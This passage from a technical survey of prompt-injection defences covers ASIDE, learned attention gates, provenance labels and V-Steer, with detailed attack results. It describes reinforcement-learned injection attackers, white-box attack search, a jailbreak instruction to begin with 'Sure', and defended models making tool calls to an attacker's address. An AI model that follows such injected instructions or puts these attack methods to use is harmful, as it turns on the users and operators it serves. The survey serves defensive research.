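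In the ISE version, the classifier was 100% accurate in the first five layers, and then its accuracy fell to about the level of the delimiter version. In the ASIDE version, it was perfect from the embeddings onwards and stayed the most accurate of all versions in later layers. This supports the idea that ISE's label fades, but the drop was small because the delimiter version had already reached 97% by layer 6.

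A second measurement tested whether the model treats data as an instruction. The researchers found a direction in layer 15 that separates typical instructions from typical input text. They then placed the SEP questions, such as the one about a group of crows, in the data and measured the share of the questions' tokens that pointed in the "instruction" direction. The share was 86% in the base model, 39% with delimiters, 37% with ISE and 15% with ASIDE.

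Both measurements show correlations. To test causation, the researchers kept the text the same and gave only the stray question its ordinary, unrotated embeddings. The model then carried out the question 27.8% of the time, up from 14.5%. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion lacked this kind of direct test. The rotation clearly affects what the model obeys, but the model still left nearly three quarters of the unrotated questions unanswered, so it must also rely on other cues, perhaps the delimiters or the surrounding text.

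A rotation is simple, so the early layers could learn to reverse it and then treat data exactly as before. To check for this, the researchers ran the ASIDE and delimiter versions on the same inputs and measured the cosine similarity of their residual streams at the last token. A value of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at a right angle. In the revised paper, the similarity starts near 0, climbs to 0.8 by layer 8 and ends at about 0.7. When ISE is compared with the delimiter version instead, it passes 0.9. The model therefore seems to undo part of ASIDE's rotation, but less fully than it undoes ISE's shift. Training two models separately also makes them differ, so the rotation may not explain all of the remaining gap.

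### A retest on a newer model

Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. After full fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca tasks, the model carried out 8.7% of the stray instructions in SEP's data, down from 71.3%, while its SEP utility fell only from 93.0% to 89.6%.

A cleaner comparison used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the weights. Two models received the same training on the same data, one with the rotation and one without it. The model without the rotation carried out 80.0% of the stray instructions, and the model with it carried out 2.1%. The rotation must have caused the difference, but partly by damaging the model. With the rotation, 23.6% of the SEP outputs had no answer or ran on until they hit the length limit, and SEP utility dropped from 95.4% to 62.5%.

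The same pair had mixed results on direct attacks. With the rotation, the ASR fell from 47.3% to 32.7% on TensorTrust, a game in which the user tries to get past an access code, but rose from 9.3% to 37.1% on Gandalf, the password test. With full fine-tuning, the ASR on Gandalf was only 2.9%, but the model broke the rules in RuLES 21.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% before any fine-tuning.

The fully fine-tuned model also had trouble reading. When Shilov and colleagues asked it to summarise two emails, one of them from a property company that wanted marketing videos, it described a request for property tax credits instead. The model had learned to read rotated text from about 47,000 short examples, after pretraining on a far larger amount of ordinary text, which may be why it picked up fragments of the emails and invented the rest. It also largely lost the ability to call tools. An assistant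 that ignores the planted instruction but misreports whether the kettle works on an induction hob would be of little use to the shop.

### How much security this provides

ASIDE is trained without attack examples, so its gains can't come from memorising what injections look like and must come from how the model handles the two roles. This makes ASIDE better evidence than most defences are that a source label alone can give some protection.

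ASIDE protects less well than training on attacks, though. On Llama-2-13B, with attack text at both ends of the data, attacks succeeded 51.2% of the time against ASIDE. On the same kind of test, Wu and colleagues got 17.1% using adversarial training and delimiters, without any source label. The experiments differ in their details, but the gap is large.

The ASIDE researchers planned to combine the rotation with training on attack examples. Shilov and colleagues did so on GPT-OSS-20B. Supervised training on the good answers to poisoned inputs lowered the share of stray SEP instructions that the model carried out to 4.0%, but about one in six outputs was empty or ran to the length limit. With DPO, nearly nine in ten outputs had one of these problems.

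The experiments in *ASIDE* include no optimised attack against either boundary. GCG would run against ASIDE as it does against an ordinary model, because gradients pass through the rotation. The results could differ greatly from those on fixed attacks. For example, Shilov and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% for GPT-OSS-20B, with no added defence, on a fixed set of injections aimed at tool-using agents, but attackers trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 97%.

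## Learned attention gates: Heads of Security

ISE, AIR and ASIDE change the vectors of untrusted tokens and rely on training to teach the model what the change means. Heads of Security (Shilov et al., October 2026) leaves the embeddings unchanged and limits how much each attention head can take from untrusted tokens.

Earlier research had found that heads specialise. Some copy text from earlier in the prompt, for example, and others help the model follow instructions. If software could reduce the influence of the shop's product page only in the heads used for following instructions, the model could still use other heads to get the information that the kettle works on induction hobs. Training sets each head's gates separately, so nobody has to choose the heads by hand.

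### How a gate works

The harness labels every token "trusted", "untrusted" or "template". The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output are trusted, tool results are untrusted, and role tags and other special tokens are template tokens. Because the user's messages are trusted, the gates don't protect against a customer who demands the discount code.

Each head has a table of nine trained numbers, one for every pairing of a reading token's label with the label of the token it reads. If the token at position $i$ has label $c_i$ and an earlier token $j$ has label $c_j$, the head's score becomes

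$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\log\sigma(g_{c_i,c_j})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the trained number $g$ into a gate between 0 and 1. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding $\log\sigma(g)$ to a token's score multiplies that token's weight by $\sigma(g)$ before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose a head gives the shop's rule and the planted sentence equal scores. Without gates, each gets a weight of 0.50. With a gate of 1 on trusted text and 0.1 on untrusted text, the weights are

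$$\frac{1}{1+0.1}=0.91\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.1}{1+0.1}=0.09$$

A gate of 0.1 lowers a score by 2.3, the same penalty as in the earlier two-token example.

Only the ratio between gates affects the attention weights. Gates of 0.5 and 0.05 would give the same weights as 1 and 0.1, and if every token in the prompt had the same label, the gates would cancel out. All gates start at the same value, so the model behaves exactly as it did without them until training changes them.

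Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes

$$80\times 9\times 64=46{,}080$$

trained numbers. The rest of the model stays frozen. SecAlign trains 349 million numbers on the same model. On GPT-OSS-20B the counts are 18,432 and 38 million. (That model's heads can also put weight on no token at all, and the gates cover this option too, which adds three numbers per head.)

Shilov and colleagues trained the gates with DPO on the preference data used for SecAlign. For comparison, they used the released Meta-SecAlign-70B and a GPT-OSS-20B version they trained with the same recipe, and they call both SecAlign. Since the data and the loss match, most of the difference in results should come from which parts of the model each method trains.

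### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

The main black-box test used RL-Hammer, an attack that Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. It trains a small Llama model to rewrite a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, into an effective injection. The attacker model writes a group of versions, and software puts each one into a tool result. A version gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the target model takes the action and 0 if it does not. Training then depends on how each version did relative to its group:

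$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight versions succeed, the successful ones score 1.73 and the others −0.58, so the attacker learns to write more like the two that worked. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is the usual result against a well-defended model. Wen and colleagues addressed this problem by training against an easier model at the same time, since some tricks that work on the easier model also work on the harder one.

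In 2025, RL-Hammer reached an attack success rate of 98% against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 99% against Meta-SecAlign-70B on the InjecAgent benchmark. InjecAgent gives the model only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use, which Wen and colleagues describe as a kind of worst case. On AgentDojo, where the model has many tools, RL-Hammer reached 51% against GPT-4o.

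Shilov and colleagues trained four attackers on 310 InjecAgent goals and tested them on 100 others. The table shows how often each attacker got the target to call the attacker's tool first. GPT-5.6 Luna is a commercial OpenAI model.

| Attacker trained against | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With gates | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
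| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

The benchmark's static injections never worked on any of the four models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the highest attack success rate was 99% with no defence, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with gates.

These large differences seem to overstate the protection. The attacker that practised on the gated model did worse against it (3%) than the attacker that practised on SecAlign (10%). Shilov and colleagues think this is because it rarely received a reward to learn from. Only 3.2% of its attempts succeeded during training (0.0% on Llama), compared with 80.2% for the SecAlign attacker. RL-Hammer mostly failed to start learning against the gates, so it is unclear how well it would do if more of its early attempts succeeded.

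The table uses GPT-OSS-20B's medium setting for how long it reasons before answering. When the researchers trained and tested at the low setting, 40% of the attacker's attempts on the gated model succeeded in training, and its ASR on the test goals was 36%. The equivalent attackers reached 82% against SecAlign and 98% against the undefended model. The gates still helped most, but the ASR against them can exceed 10%.

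Other attacks might also get past the gates more easily. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes AutoInject, another attack trained by reinforcement learning, which reached 21.88% on Meta-SecAlign-70B with fewer queries and less access than RL-Hammer. Shilov and colleagues did not test the gates against AutoInject, or compare them with SecOPD or SecPO, the 2026 training methods that resisted adaptive attacks much better than Meta-SecAlign.

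The InjecAgent experiments also revealed a problem with an older result. SecAlign's own test software gives Meta-SecAlign-70B an ASR of 0.5% on this benchmark. When Shilov and colleagues reproduced that set-up on their 100 test goals, 90% to 95% of the model's outputs were not valid next steps, and most of these just repeated the user's tool call. The software counts such outputs as failed attacks, which lowers the ASR. With the tool results in separate messages, the same model's ASR was 5%.

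### White-box attacks

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for better white-box attacks. A coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, receives the code of more than 30 known attack algorithms. It writes a new variant, runs it within a fixed computing budget, studies the result and tries again. One resulting algorithm made Meta-SecAlign-70B print "Hacked" in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The agent had developed this algorithm on other models, using random token strings as targets.

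Five of the six people behind Claudini also worked on Heads of Security, so they knew both the attack and the defence well. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to write 50 variants of the attack aimed at the gated GPT-OSS-20B, with six AgentDojo cases for practice. The variant they chose succeeded on three of the six. They then ran it on 100 AgentDojo cases and the 100 InjecAgent test goals, optimising a separate 120-token string for each.

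The gates made the attack require about three times as much computation. The attack needed about $6\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per case to succeed on half of the AgentDojo cases against the gates, and 2.2 to $2.3\times10^{16}$ against SecAlign or the undefended model. On InjecAgent it needed $3.0\times10^{16}$ against the gates and less than $10^{16}$ against the other two. With the full budget of $10^{17}$ operations, it succeeded on 90% of the InjecAgent goals against the gates, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign.

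A factor of three matters little at this scale. An H100, a common data-centre processor, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, so $6\times10^{16}$ operations would take about a minute in theory and perhaps several minutes in practice. That is far less than the day on a cluster that Nasr and colleagues use as their yardstick.

Shilov and colleagues started from the Claudini algorithm, which had an attack success rate of only 2% on InjecAgent against the gates, compared with 31% against the undefended model. If they had not adapted the attack to the gates, the gates would have looked almost unbreakable.

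On Llama-3.3-70B each attack had fifty times the budget, which limited the test to 20 AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded on 12 of them against the undefended model, 6 against SecAlign and 7 against the gates. Twenty cases are too few to tell which defence helped more.

### Worked examples and longer conversations

Standard knowledge tests often put a few solved questions before the one the model has to answer. This practice, called few-shot prompting, usually makes the expected format clear, but it severely lowered Meta-SecAlign-70B's scores, shown below. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests.

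| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | With SecAlign | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no solved questions | 93.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K, one solved question | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| MMLU, no solved questions | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| MMLU, five solved questions | 82.8% | 28.4% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, five solved questions | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The SecAlign model often answered one of the solved questions instead of the last one. Putting each solved question in its own turn of the conversation brought its MMLU score back up to 81.7%. The damage was smaller on GPT-OSS-20B. With five solved questions, SecAlign lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 68.3% to 59.4%, ASIDE to 52.1%, and the gates to 67.2%.

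SecAlign also performed poorly in multi-turn conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 conversations, each with three unrelated requests, one of which came with untrusted data. Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% to 100% of the requests at each turn, and the gated version did about as well. SecAlign completed only 43% of the second requests when the data came in that turn. When the data came in the first turn, SecAlign completed only 71% of the second requests and 82% of the third, although those turns were fully trusted.

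In one of these conversations, a user asked about Thai food and then asked how to prepare the dish named in the data, which was chocolate chip cookies. The model gave a recipe for pad thai. When the user next asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model went back to the pad thai. Similarly, the shop's assistant could keep talking about a kettle after a customer has moved on to asking about returns.

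Shilov and colleagues blame the training data, which contains only single exchanges. Fine-tuning millions of weights on this data can teach a model habits that work only in single exchanges, while the gates have too few parameters to learn them. They add that more varied data might well fix SecAlign, so hierarchy training does not inevitably cause these failures.

The good few-shot scores on prompts that contain only trusted text follow almost directly from the design. On these prompts, the gates can shift attention only between ordinary text and template tokens (and, on GPT-OSS-20B, the option of attending to nothing), so they can do little harm. The harder test is whether a gated model can still work with untrusted text.

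### Using tools through the gates

On AgentDojo, the gated Llama-3.3-70B completed 58.5% of the tasks when not under attack, slightly more than the undefended model's 53.7%, and the static attack success rate (ASR) fell from 23.1% to 0.9%. SecAlign completed more tasks, 67.0%, but had a higher ASR of 2.1%.

AgentDyn runs in the same software but covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The gates cut the share of tasks completed there from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. The attack success rate was 18.5% with no defence, 5.4% with SecAlign and 1.4% with gates. Shilov and colleagues do not explain the drop in completed tasks. The tasks may depend more on details in the tool results, which many gated heads attend to less, but this is a guess.

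On GPT-OSS-20B, the gates trade utility for security. The researchers trained them at four learning rates. From the lowest rate to the highest, the ASR on AgentDyn fell from 8.9% to 0.9%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 55.0% to 41.7%. The undefended model had an ASR of 38.2% and completed 58.3% of tasks when there was no attack. The headline results come from the highest learning rate, so a developer who wants that level of protection might have to accept the lower utility.

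In LLMail-Inject, a set of injections from a public contest, the model had to summarise emails, some of which contained instructions to send a message. SecAlign raised Llama-3.3-70B's ASR from 2.1% to 12.7%, because the model made tool calls nobody had asked for in 30% of cases and sometimes filled in the attacker's address. With gates, the ASR was 0.0%.

ASIDE could barely use tools. The GPT-OSS-20B version that Shilov and colleagues selected completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks without an attack and none of the 60 in AgentDyn. In 79 of the AgentDojo tasks, it never got a result from any tool. When asked to carry out a to-do list on a website, it wrote that it was fetching the list and stopped there. In another task, it read a bill and then printed something that looked like a tool call instead of paying. Its ASR was 0% on both benchmarks because it could rarely use the tools an attack would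 need.

The rotation itself seems to cause this. With the same LoRA fine-tuning, the model completed 64.2% of the AgentDojo tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it. The experiments in *ASIDE* could not have revealed the problem because they used only single exchanges.

### What the gates learned

A simpler defence needs no training and reduces attention to untrusted text by the same amount in every head. Shilov and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows the results on AgentDojo. Its first column gives the factor applied to an untrusted token's attention weight before rescaling.

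| Gate on untrusted text | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.09 in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.04 in every head | 22.6% | below 0.4% |
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

The learned gates reached the low ASR without the large loss of utility, so it matters which heads read less.

For trusted tokens, which include everything the model writes, the researchers measured each head's shift as

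$$\Delta=\log\sigma(g_{\mathrm{T},\mathrm{T}})-\log\sigma(g_{\mathrm{T},\mathrm{U}})$$

where T stands for trusted and U for untrusted. In the example with gates of 1 and 0.1, $\Delta$ is 2.3. Most heads have a positive value and take relatively less from untrusted text. The researchers call these red heads, after their colour in a heat map. A minority, the blue heads, have a negative value and take relatively more.

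Perhaps unexpectedly, training against prompt injection makes the blue heads attend more to the attacker's text. Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model detect injections. They tested this with a task from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), who argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an agent should report suspicious content as well as resist it. The model summarises emails from LLMail-Inject and has to flag any injected instructions.

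The undefended GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11.0% of the injections. With only the blue heads' gates switched on, it flagged 28.2%, which supports the suspicion. With only the red heads' gates it flagged 3.6%, and with all the gates 3.1%. In the full defence, the red heads cancel the benefit of the blue ones, and the model flags fewer attacks than it does undefended. Every version sent the attacker's email less than 1% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about whether the blue gates alone would be a good defence.

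Hierarchy training can have the same drawback. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that Llama-3.3-70B flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign-70B only 54.6%, although neither sent the email. A defence that ignores injections without flagging them would protect the shop's code today but leave the planted review on the page, where its author could keep rewriting it until it worked.

Shilov and colleagues also used the role probes of Ye and colleagues to see how the gates affect the model's representation of sources. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, probes on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B usually failed to identify tool results as such. With the gates, the probes were much more accurate at most depths, and the injected text scored lower on Userness.

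The better probe accuracy fits the idea that role confusion causes injections to succeed, but it may have a simpler explanation. The gates also control what untrusted tokens attend to, so the label leaves a trace in those tokens' residual streams. The researchers trained the gated model's probes with the labels switched on, so a probe could learn to recognise this trace. In that case, the better accuracy would show that the label can be read from the residual stream, but not necessarily that it changed how the model determines which instructions to follow.

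### One table for every head: the Provenance-Aware Transformer

The Provenance-Aware Transformer (Zhang et al., September 2026), described earlier, combines a label vector at the input with a table $B$ of numbers added to attention scores. It has four labels, for the system prompt, the model's own output, the user and untrusted data. All layers and heads share one $4\times4$ table, so it has 16 numbers, compared with 46,080 for Heads of Security on Llama-3.3-70B.

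The table has so few numbers because the rest of the model adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, first on 105,000 ordinary examples with labels and then on 60,200 examples, about 40% of which contained injections. The first stage protected utility. Without it, Llama-3-8B resisted injections just as well, but its answers beat the original model's in only 28.7% of comparisons, versus 48.8% with both stages.

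The labels helped most on kinds of tasks and injections that were not in the training data. On one such test set, Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 0.03% with the full design, and 17.8% after the same training without labels or attention changes.

In the white-box test, the researchers optimised attacks against Llama-3-8B for 2,000 steps. GCG succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model, 3.2% after training without labels and 1.4% with the full design. The corresponding rates for NeuralExec, which optimises a reusable trigger text, were 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6%, though the paper's running text gives 47.8% for the original model and 0.9% for the full design. Training without labels therefore provided nearly all of the protection against GCG, while adding the labels and the attention table made a large difference against NeuralExec.

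Zhang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the labels, since no wording can change the label of an attacker's token. But wording can't change the labels in Heads of Security either, and the white-box attack there still reached 90%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GCG and NeuralExec had to find one string that worked across many prompts, whereas the attack on the gates optimised a new string for each case and had already gone through 50 rounds of adaptation.

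The shared table may also be harder to attack simply because it blocks more. Every head starts with the same strong penalty on untrusted tokens. When Shilov and colleagues strongly suppressed untrusted text in every head of GPT-OSS-20B, the model completed few of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues' model might do better because its weights were trained with the table in place, but their utility test uses only ordinary user requests, so it doesn't measure how well the model reads untrusted text.

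They acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate content labeled untrusted as much as it suppresses an injection. They suggest dividing retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted. The shop could then mark the manufacturer's specifications as trusted and the customer reviews as untrusted, if its harness receives them separately and no stranger can edit the specifications.

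## Strengthening the system prompt while the model runs: attention boosting and V-Steer

The gates in Heads of Security don't protect the shop's discount code from a customer who demands it. For that, the shop can strengthen its own rule while the model runs. Early methods for this increase the model's attention to a chosen span of text, and V-Steer, from July 2026, scales the values that the model has stored for the span. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

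### Three ways to boost attention

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA to let users emphasise part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the chosen span by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Multiplying the weights inside the span by 100 before rescaling would have the same effect.

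Multiplying a weight in this way is equivalent to adding a number to the token's score before the softmax. If token $j$ has score $s_j$, attention weight $a_j$ and multiplier $m_j$, its new weight is

$$\frac{m_j a_j}{\sum_i m_i a_i}=\frac{m_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_i m_i e^{s_i}}=\frac{e^{s_j+\log m_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i+\log m_i}}$$

The first step works because every $a_i$ has the same denominator, which cancels. In the earlier two-token example, multiplying the weight of the shop's rule by 10 gives the same attention split as lowering the planted sentence's score by 2.3, because $\log 10$ is about 2.3. Boosting is therefore the same operation as the learned per-head gates of Shilov and colleagues, except that a person or a formula chooses the numbers.

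To choose which heads PASTA should steer, Zhang and colleagues steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that helped on all of them. Steering 50 to 100 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads worked best. Using PASTA to emphasise an instruction to answer in JSON raised the share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6%, while putting asterisks around the instruction, without PASTA, lowered it to 18.6%. But a model can follow the emphasised instruction and get the rest of the task wrong. On GPT-J, an older model, PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share of outputs containing the correct answer fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

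Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid the search for heads. Their method, SpotLight, is unrelated to spotlighting, the prompting technique. It acts on every head, but only where the span receives less than a target share of attention. If $\psi$ is the current share and $\psi^{*}$ the target, SpotLight adds

$$\log\frac{\psi^{*}}{\psi}$$

to the score of each token in the span. Suppose the target is 10% and a head gives the span 5%. SpotLight doubles the span's weights, and after rescaling the span has 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%. The target needs care. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reimplemented the method and found that a target of 30% significantly degraded performance, so it used 10%, as Venkateswaran and Contractor do.

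The simplest rule is InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025). It adds the same constant to the span's scores in every head and layer, which multiplies the weights by up to 20 before rescaling. When the instruction was to answer with a given emotion, boosting it raised Llama-3-8B's success rate from 69.3% to 88.0%. SpotLight did better on this test, at 92.7%, but at high settings it made the model stray from the user's question. When a user asked how to define art and the instruction called for sadness, the model described being sad and did not discuss art.

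### What these methods were tested on

The PASTA experiments cover formatting, replacing pronouns, identifying people's occupations and using updated facts. They include no attacks.

Venkateswaran and Contractor ran something closer to a security test on SpotLight. They wrote system prompts that listed harmful topics and told the model to answer "I cannot answer" when a request touched on them, then tested it with fixed sets of harmful and harmless requests. On one set, WildJailbreak, SpotLight raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 6.2% across seven models and hardly changed the answers to harmless ones. PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless request. *The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that attention boosting can only strengthen an instruction, so it can't help when a safety rule already makes a model refuse too much.

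The InstABoost experiments on jailbreaking measure attack rather than defence. The boosted instruction tells the model to begin with "Sure" and to answer even if the answer may be harmful. Boosting it raised the success rate from 0% to 59.4%, so the method can benefit whoever chooses which text to boost. Boosting an instruction to be respectful and non-toxic, which is nearer to what an operator would want, did not help. The success rate was 64% without the boost and 62% with it.

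Guardieiro and colleagues also have a theory of how much protection a boost can give. They use a simplified model of a transformer in which instructions act as rules that compete for attention. Let $m$ be the number of the operator's rules that apply at some step, $k$ the number of competing rules, and $M$ the multiplier. To override the operator, the competing text has to push harder than before by a factor of about

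$$\frac{mM+k}{m+k}$$

With $M=10$, the factor is 5.5 when there is one rule on each side, but only 1.09 when one operator rule competes with 99 others. An attacker who can write a long message could therefore dilute the boost. In experiments on a small model trained to apply logical rules, an attacker had to repeat the hostile text more times for it to work when the boost was larger.

*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) studied students' attempts to manipulate an AI grader and measured how much attention the small model Qwen3-4B gave to different defensive instructions. The instructions that received more attention were not necessarily better at suppressing the attack.

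### How V-Steer works

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, by Siqi Zeng, Sewoong Lee and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, introduced V-Steer for conflicts between a higher-ranked span of text and a lower-ranked one, such as when the system prompt specifies English and the user asks for French.

The model first reads the whole prompt once, as it normally would. This pass fills the KV cache and scores every possible first token of the answer. V-Steer takes the highest-scoring token, say "Je".

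It then works out how much each part of the prompt contributed to that score. In a given head, a token at position $t$ contributes its value vector $v_t$, weighted by the attention weight $a_t$. The head's output matrix $W_O$ carries this into the residual stream, and a vector $r_y$ converts the stream into the score for token $y$. The direct contribution is

$$c_t=a_t\,r_y^{\top}W_O\,v_t$$

Adding up $c_t$ over the system's phrase gives $\phi_{\mathrm{sys}}$, and adding it up over the user's phrase gives $\phi_{\mathrm{user}}$. Zeng had compared such totals in *Who is In Charge?* to study why models defer to users. V-Steer uses them to select heads, which replaces PASTA's long search. It picks every head where

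$$\phi_{\mathrm{user}}>\phi_{\mathrm{sys}}+\epsilon$$

with $\epsilon$ as a small margin. In many models, including Llama 3, several heads share one set of cached values. V-Steer edits the shared values if any of those heads meets the condition.

The edit itself multiplies the cached values of the system's phrase by 3.5 and those of the user's phrase by 0.25. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so scaling a value has the same effect on the sum as scaling its attention weight:

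$$\sum_t a_t\,(m_t v_t)=\sum_t (a_t m_t)\,v_t$$

Unlike attention boosting, V-Steer does not rescale the attention weights afterwards, so the rest of the prompt, such as the user's question, keeps its original weight. The model then writes its whole answer from the edited cache.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one selected head the system's phrase adds 0.2 to the score of "Je" and the user's phrase adds 0.6. After the edit, the contributions are

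$$0.2\times3.5=0.70\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.6\times0.25=0.15$$

The system's phrase now dominates, but the total the head adds to the score of "Je" has risen slightly, from 0.80 to 0.85. The answer can still change because the same values affect the scores of other words. If the system's phrase also added 0.5 to the score of "I" before the edit and the user's phrase added nothing, the edit raises the head's contribution to "I" from 0.5 to 1.75. The head added 0.30 more to "Je" than to "I" before the edit, and it adds 0.90 more to "I" than to "Je" after it.

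The selection rule compares how much each span contributes to the next word, regardless of whether that word is consistent with the system prompt. V-Steer can therefore edit heads even when the output would have complied without the edit.

### Conflicts about format

Geng and colleagues built the Control Illusion benchmark from 100 everyday writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as writing at least ten sentences or fewer than five, and using all capitals or all lowercase. Each pair is tested both ways, with the system giving one requirement and the user the other, which makes 1,200 cases. A program checks which requirement the answer satisfies. When given only one requirement, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system and the user disagreed, GPT-4o followed only the system's requirement in 40.8% of cases on average, and Llama-3.1-8B in 10.1%.

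The table shows how often three models followed the system prompt on the version with short prompts. For the second column, the system prompt adds that the model must always follow the requirement.

| Model | No defence | Emphasis in the prompt | V-Steer on the exact phrases | V-Steer on whole messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 74.2% | 69.4% |
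| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 83.2% | 85.4% |

The pattern was similar with longer prompts and when the task was repeated in both messages. In all twelve combinations, compliance was between 4% and 18% without V-Steer and between 70% and 92% when V-Steer was applied to the exact phrases. With V-Steer, Llama-3.1-8B complied 83.5% of the time, about as often as it follows a single short requirement with nothing to contradict it (80.3%), so the edit removed nearly all of the conflict's effect on compliance.

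V-Steer's effect depends on which heads it edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6%, and editing only the heads that V-Steer had not selected gave 5.4%, slightly worse than no edit. Editing every head worked as well as V-Steer's selection, at 83.9%, but repetitive, broken output rose from 0.02% to 0.29%, though it remained rare.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues also compared V-Steer with PASTA's form of attention boosting, using either V-Steer's heads or all heads. Boosting reached 58% to 79%, below V-Steer in every setting. It was also slower, taking 24.7 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.4 for V-Steer and 10.3 with no edit. Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, but a method that edits those weights has to build the table for every new token. V-Steer edits the cache once and doesn't change the attention software. The 2.4-fold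 slowdown probably depends on the implementation, since some newer software can add a number to the attention scores without building the table.

The results for editing exact phrases depend on the benchmark's record of which words conflict. The shop's harness has the start and end positions of the customer's message, but no record of which sentence in it breaks a rule. Editing whole messages requires only those positions, and it worked nearly as well in most settings. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B on long prompts with a repeated task, where compliance was 49.0%, compared with 79.2% for exact phrases. Using the model's own attention patterns to find the conflicting phrases worked much less well, with 34.2% compliance on the short prompts.

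### Conflicts about tasks and secrets

Formatting conflicts don't involve an attacker. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test with 3,538 examples and nine tasks in four categories: following rules, carrying out tasks, safety and tool use. System messages have the highest priority, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Each task has a version where the instructions conflict, a version where they agree, and a version that puts everything in a single user message to measure the model's baseline performance. GPT-4o scored 91.9% on the single-message version and 70.0% under conflict, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.3% and 14.0%.

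The safety category is most similar to the shop's problem. The system prompt contains an access code and tells the model to say "Access Granted" only to a user who enters it. Some attacks are meant to make the model say the phrase without the code, and others are meant to extract the code.

The next table compares V-Steer with three forms of hierarchy training on Llama-3.1-8B, using the versions with conflicts. Two of the models were trained on RealGuardrails, a dataset that Mu and colleagues built from real system prompts. The third was trained on synthetic conflicts, with programs checking its answers. The "reminder" is a paragraph in the prompt that states the ranking.

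| Method | Rules | Tasks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.8% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| RealGuardrails, supervised | 25.2% | 31.4% | 77.1% |
| RealGuardrails, supervised and DPO | 64.9% | 51.2% | 85.5% |
| Synthetic conflicts, reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| V-Steer | 70.8% | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| V-Steer with reminder | 67.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| V-Steer on whole messages | 71.3% | 10.0% | 61.5% |
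| V-Steer on whole messages, with reminder | 67.6% | 31.8% | 75.4% |

V-Steer scores highest on rules, which resemble the conflicts in Control Illusion, but training scores highest on safety, at 85.5% compared with 39.1% for standard V-Steer and 75.4% for the variant that does best there. That variant scored only 31.8% on tasks because it weakens the user's whole message, including the text the model has to work on. An operator would have to choose one variant, so taking the best score in each column overstates how well V-Steer would perform.

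Training also produced the higher safety score on Qwen2.5-7B, 61.2% versus 46.3%, but it did not do so reliably. The Qwen version of the DPO model that did so well on Llama scored only 20.7%.

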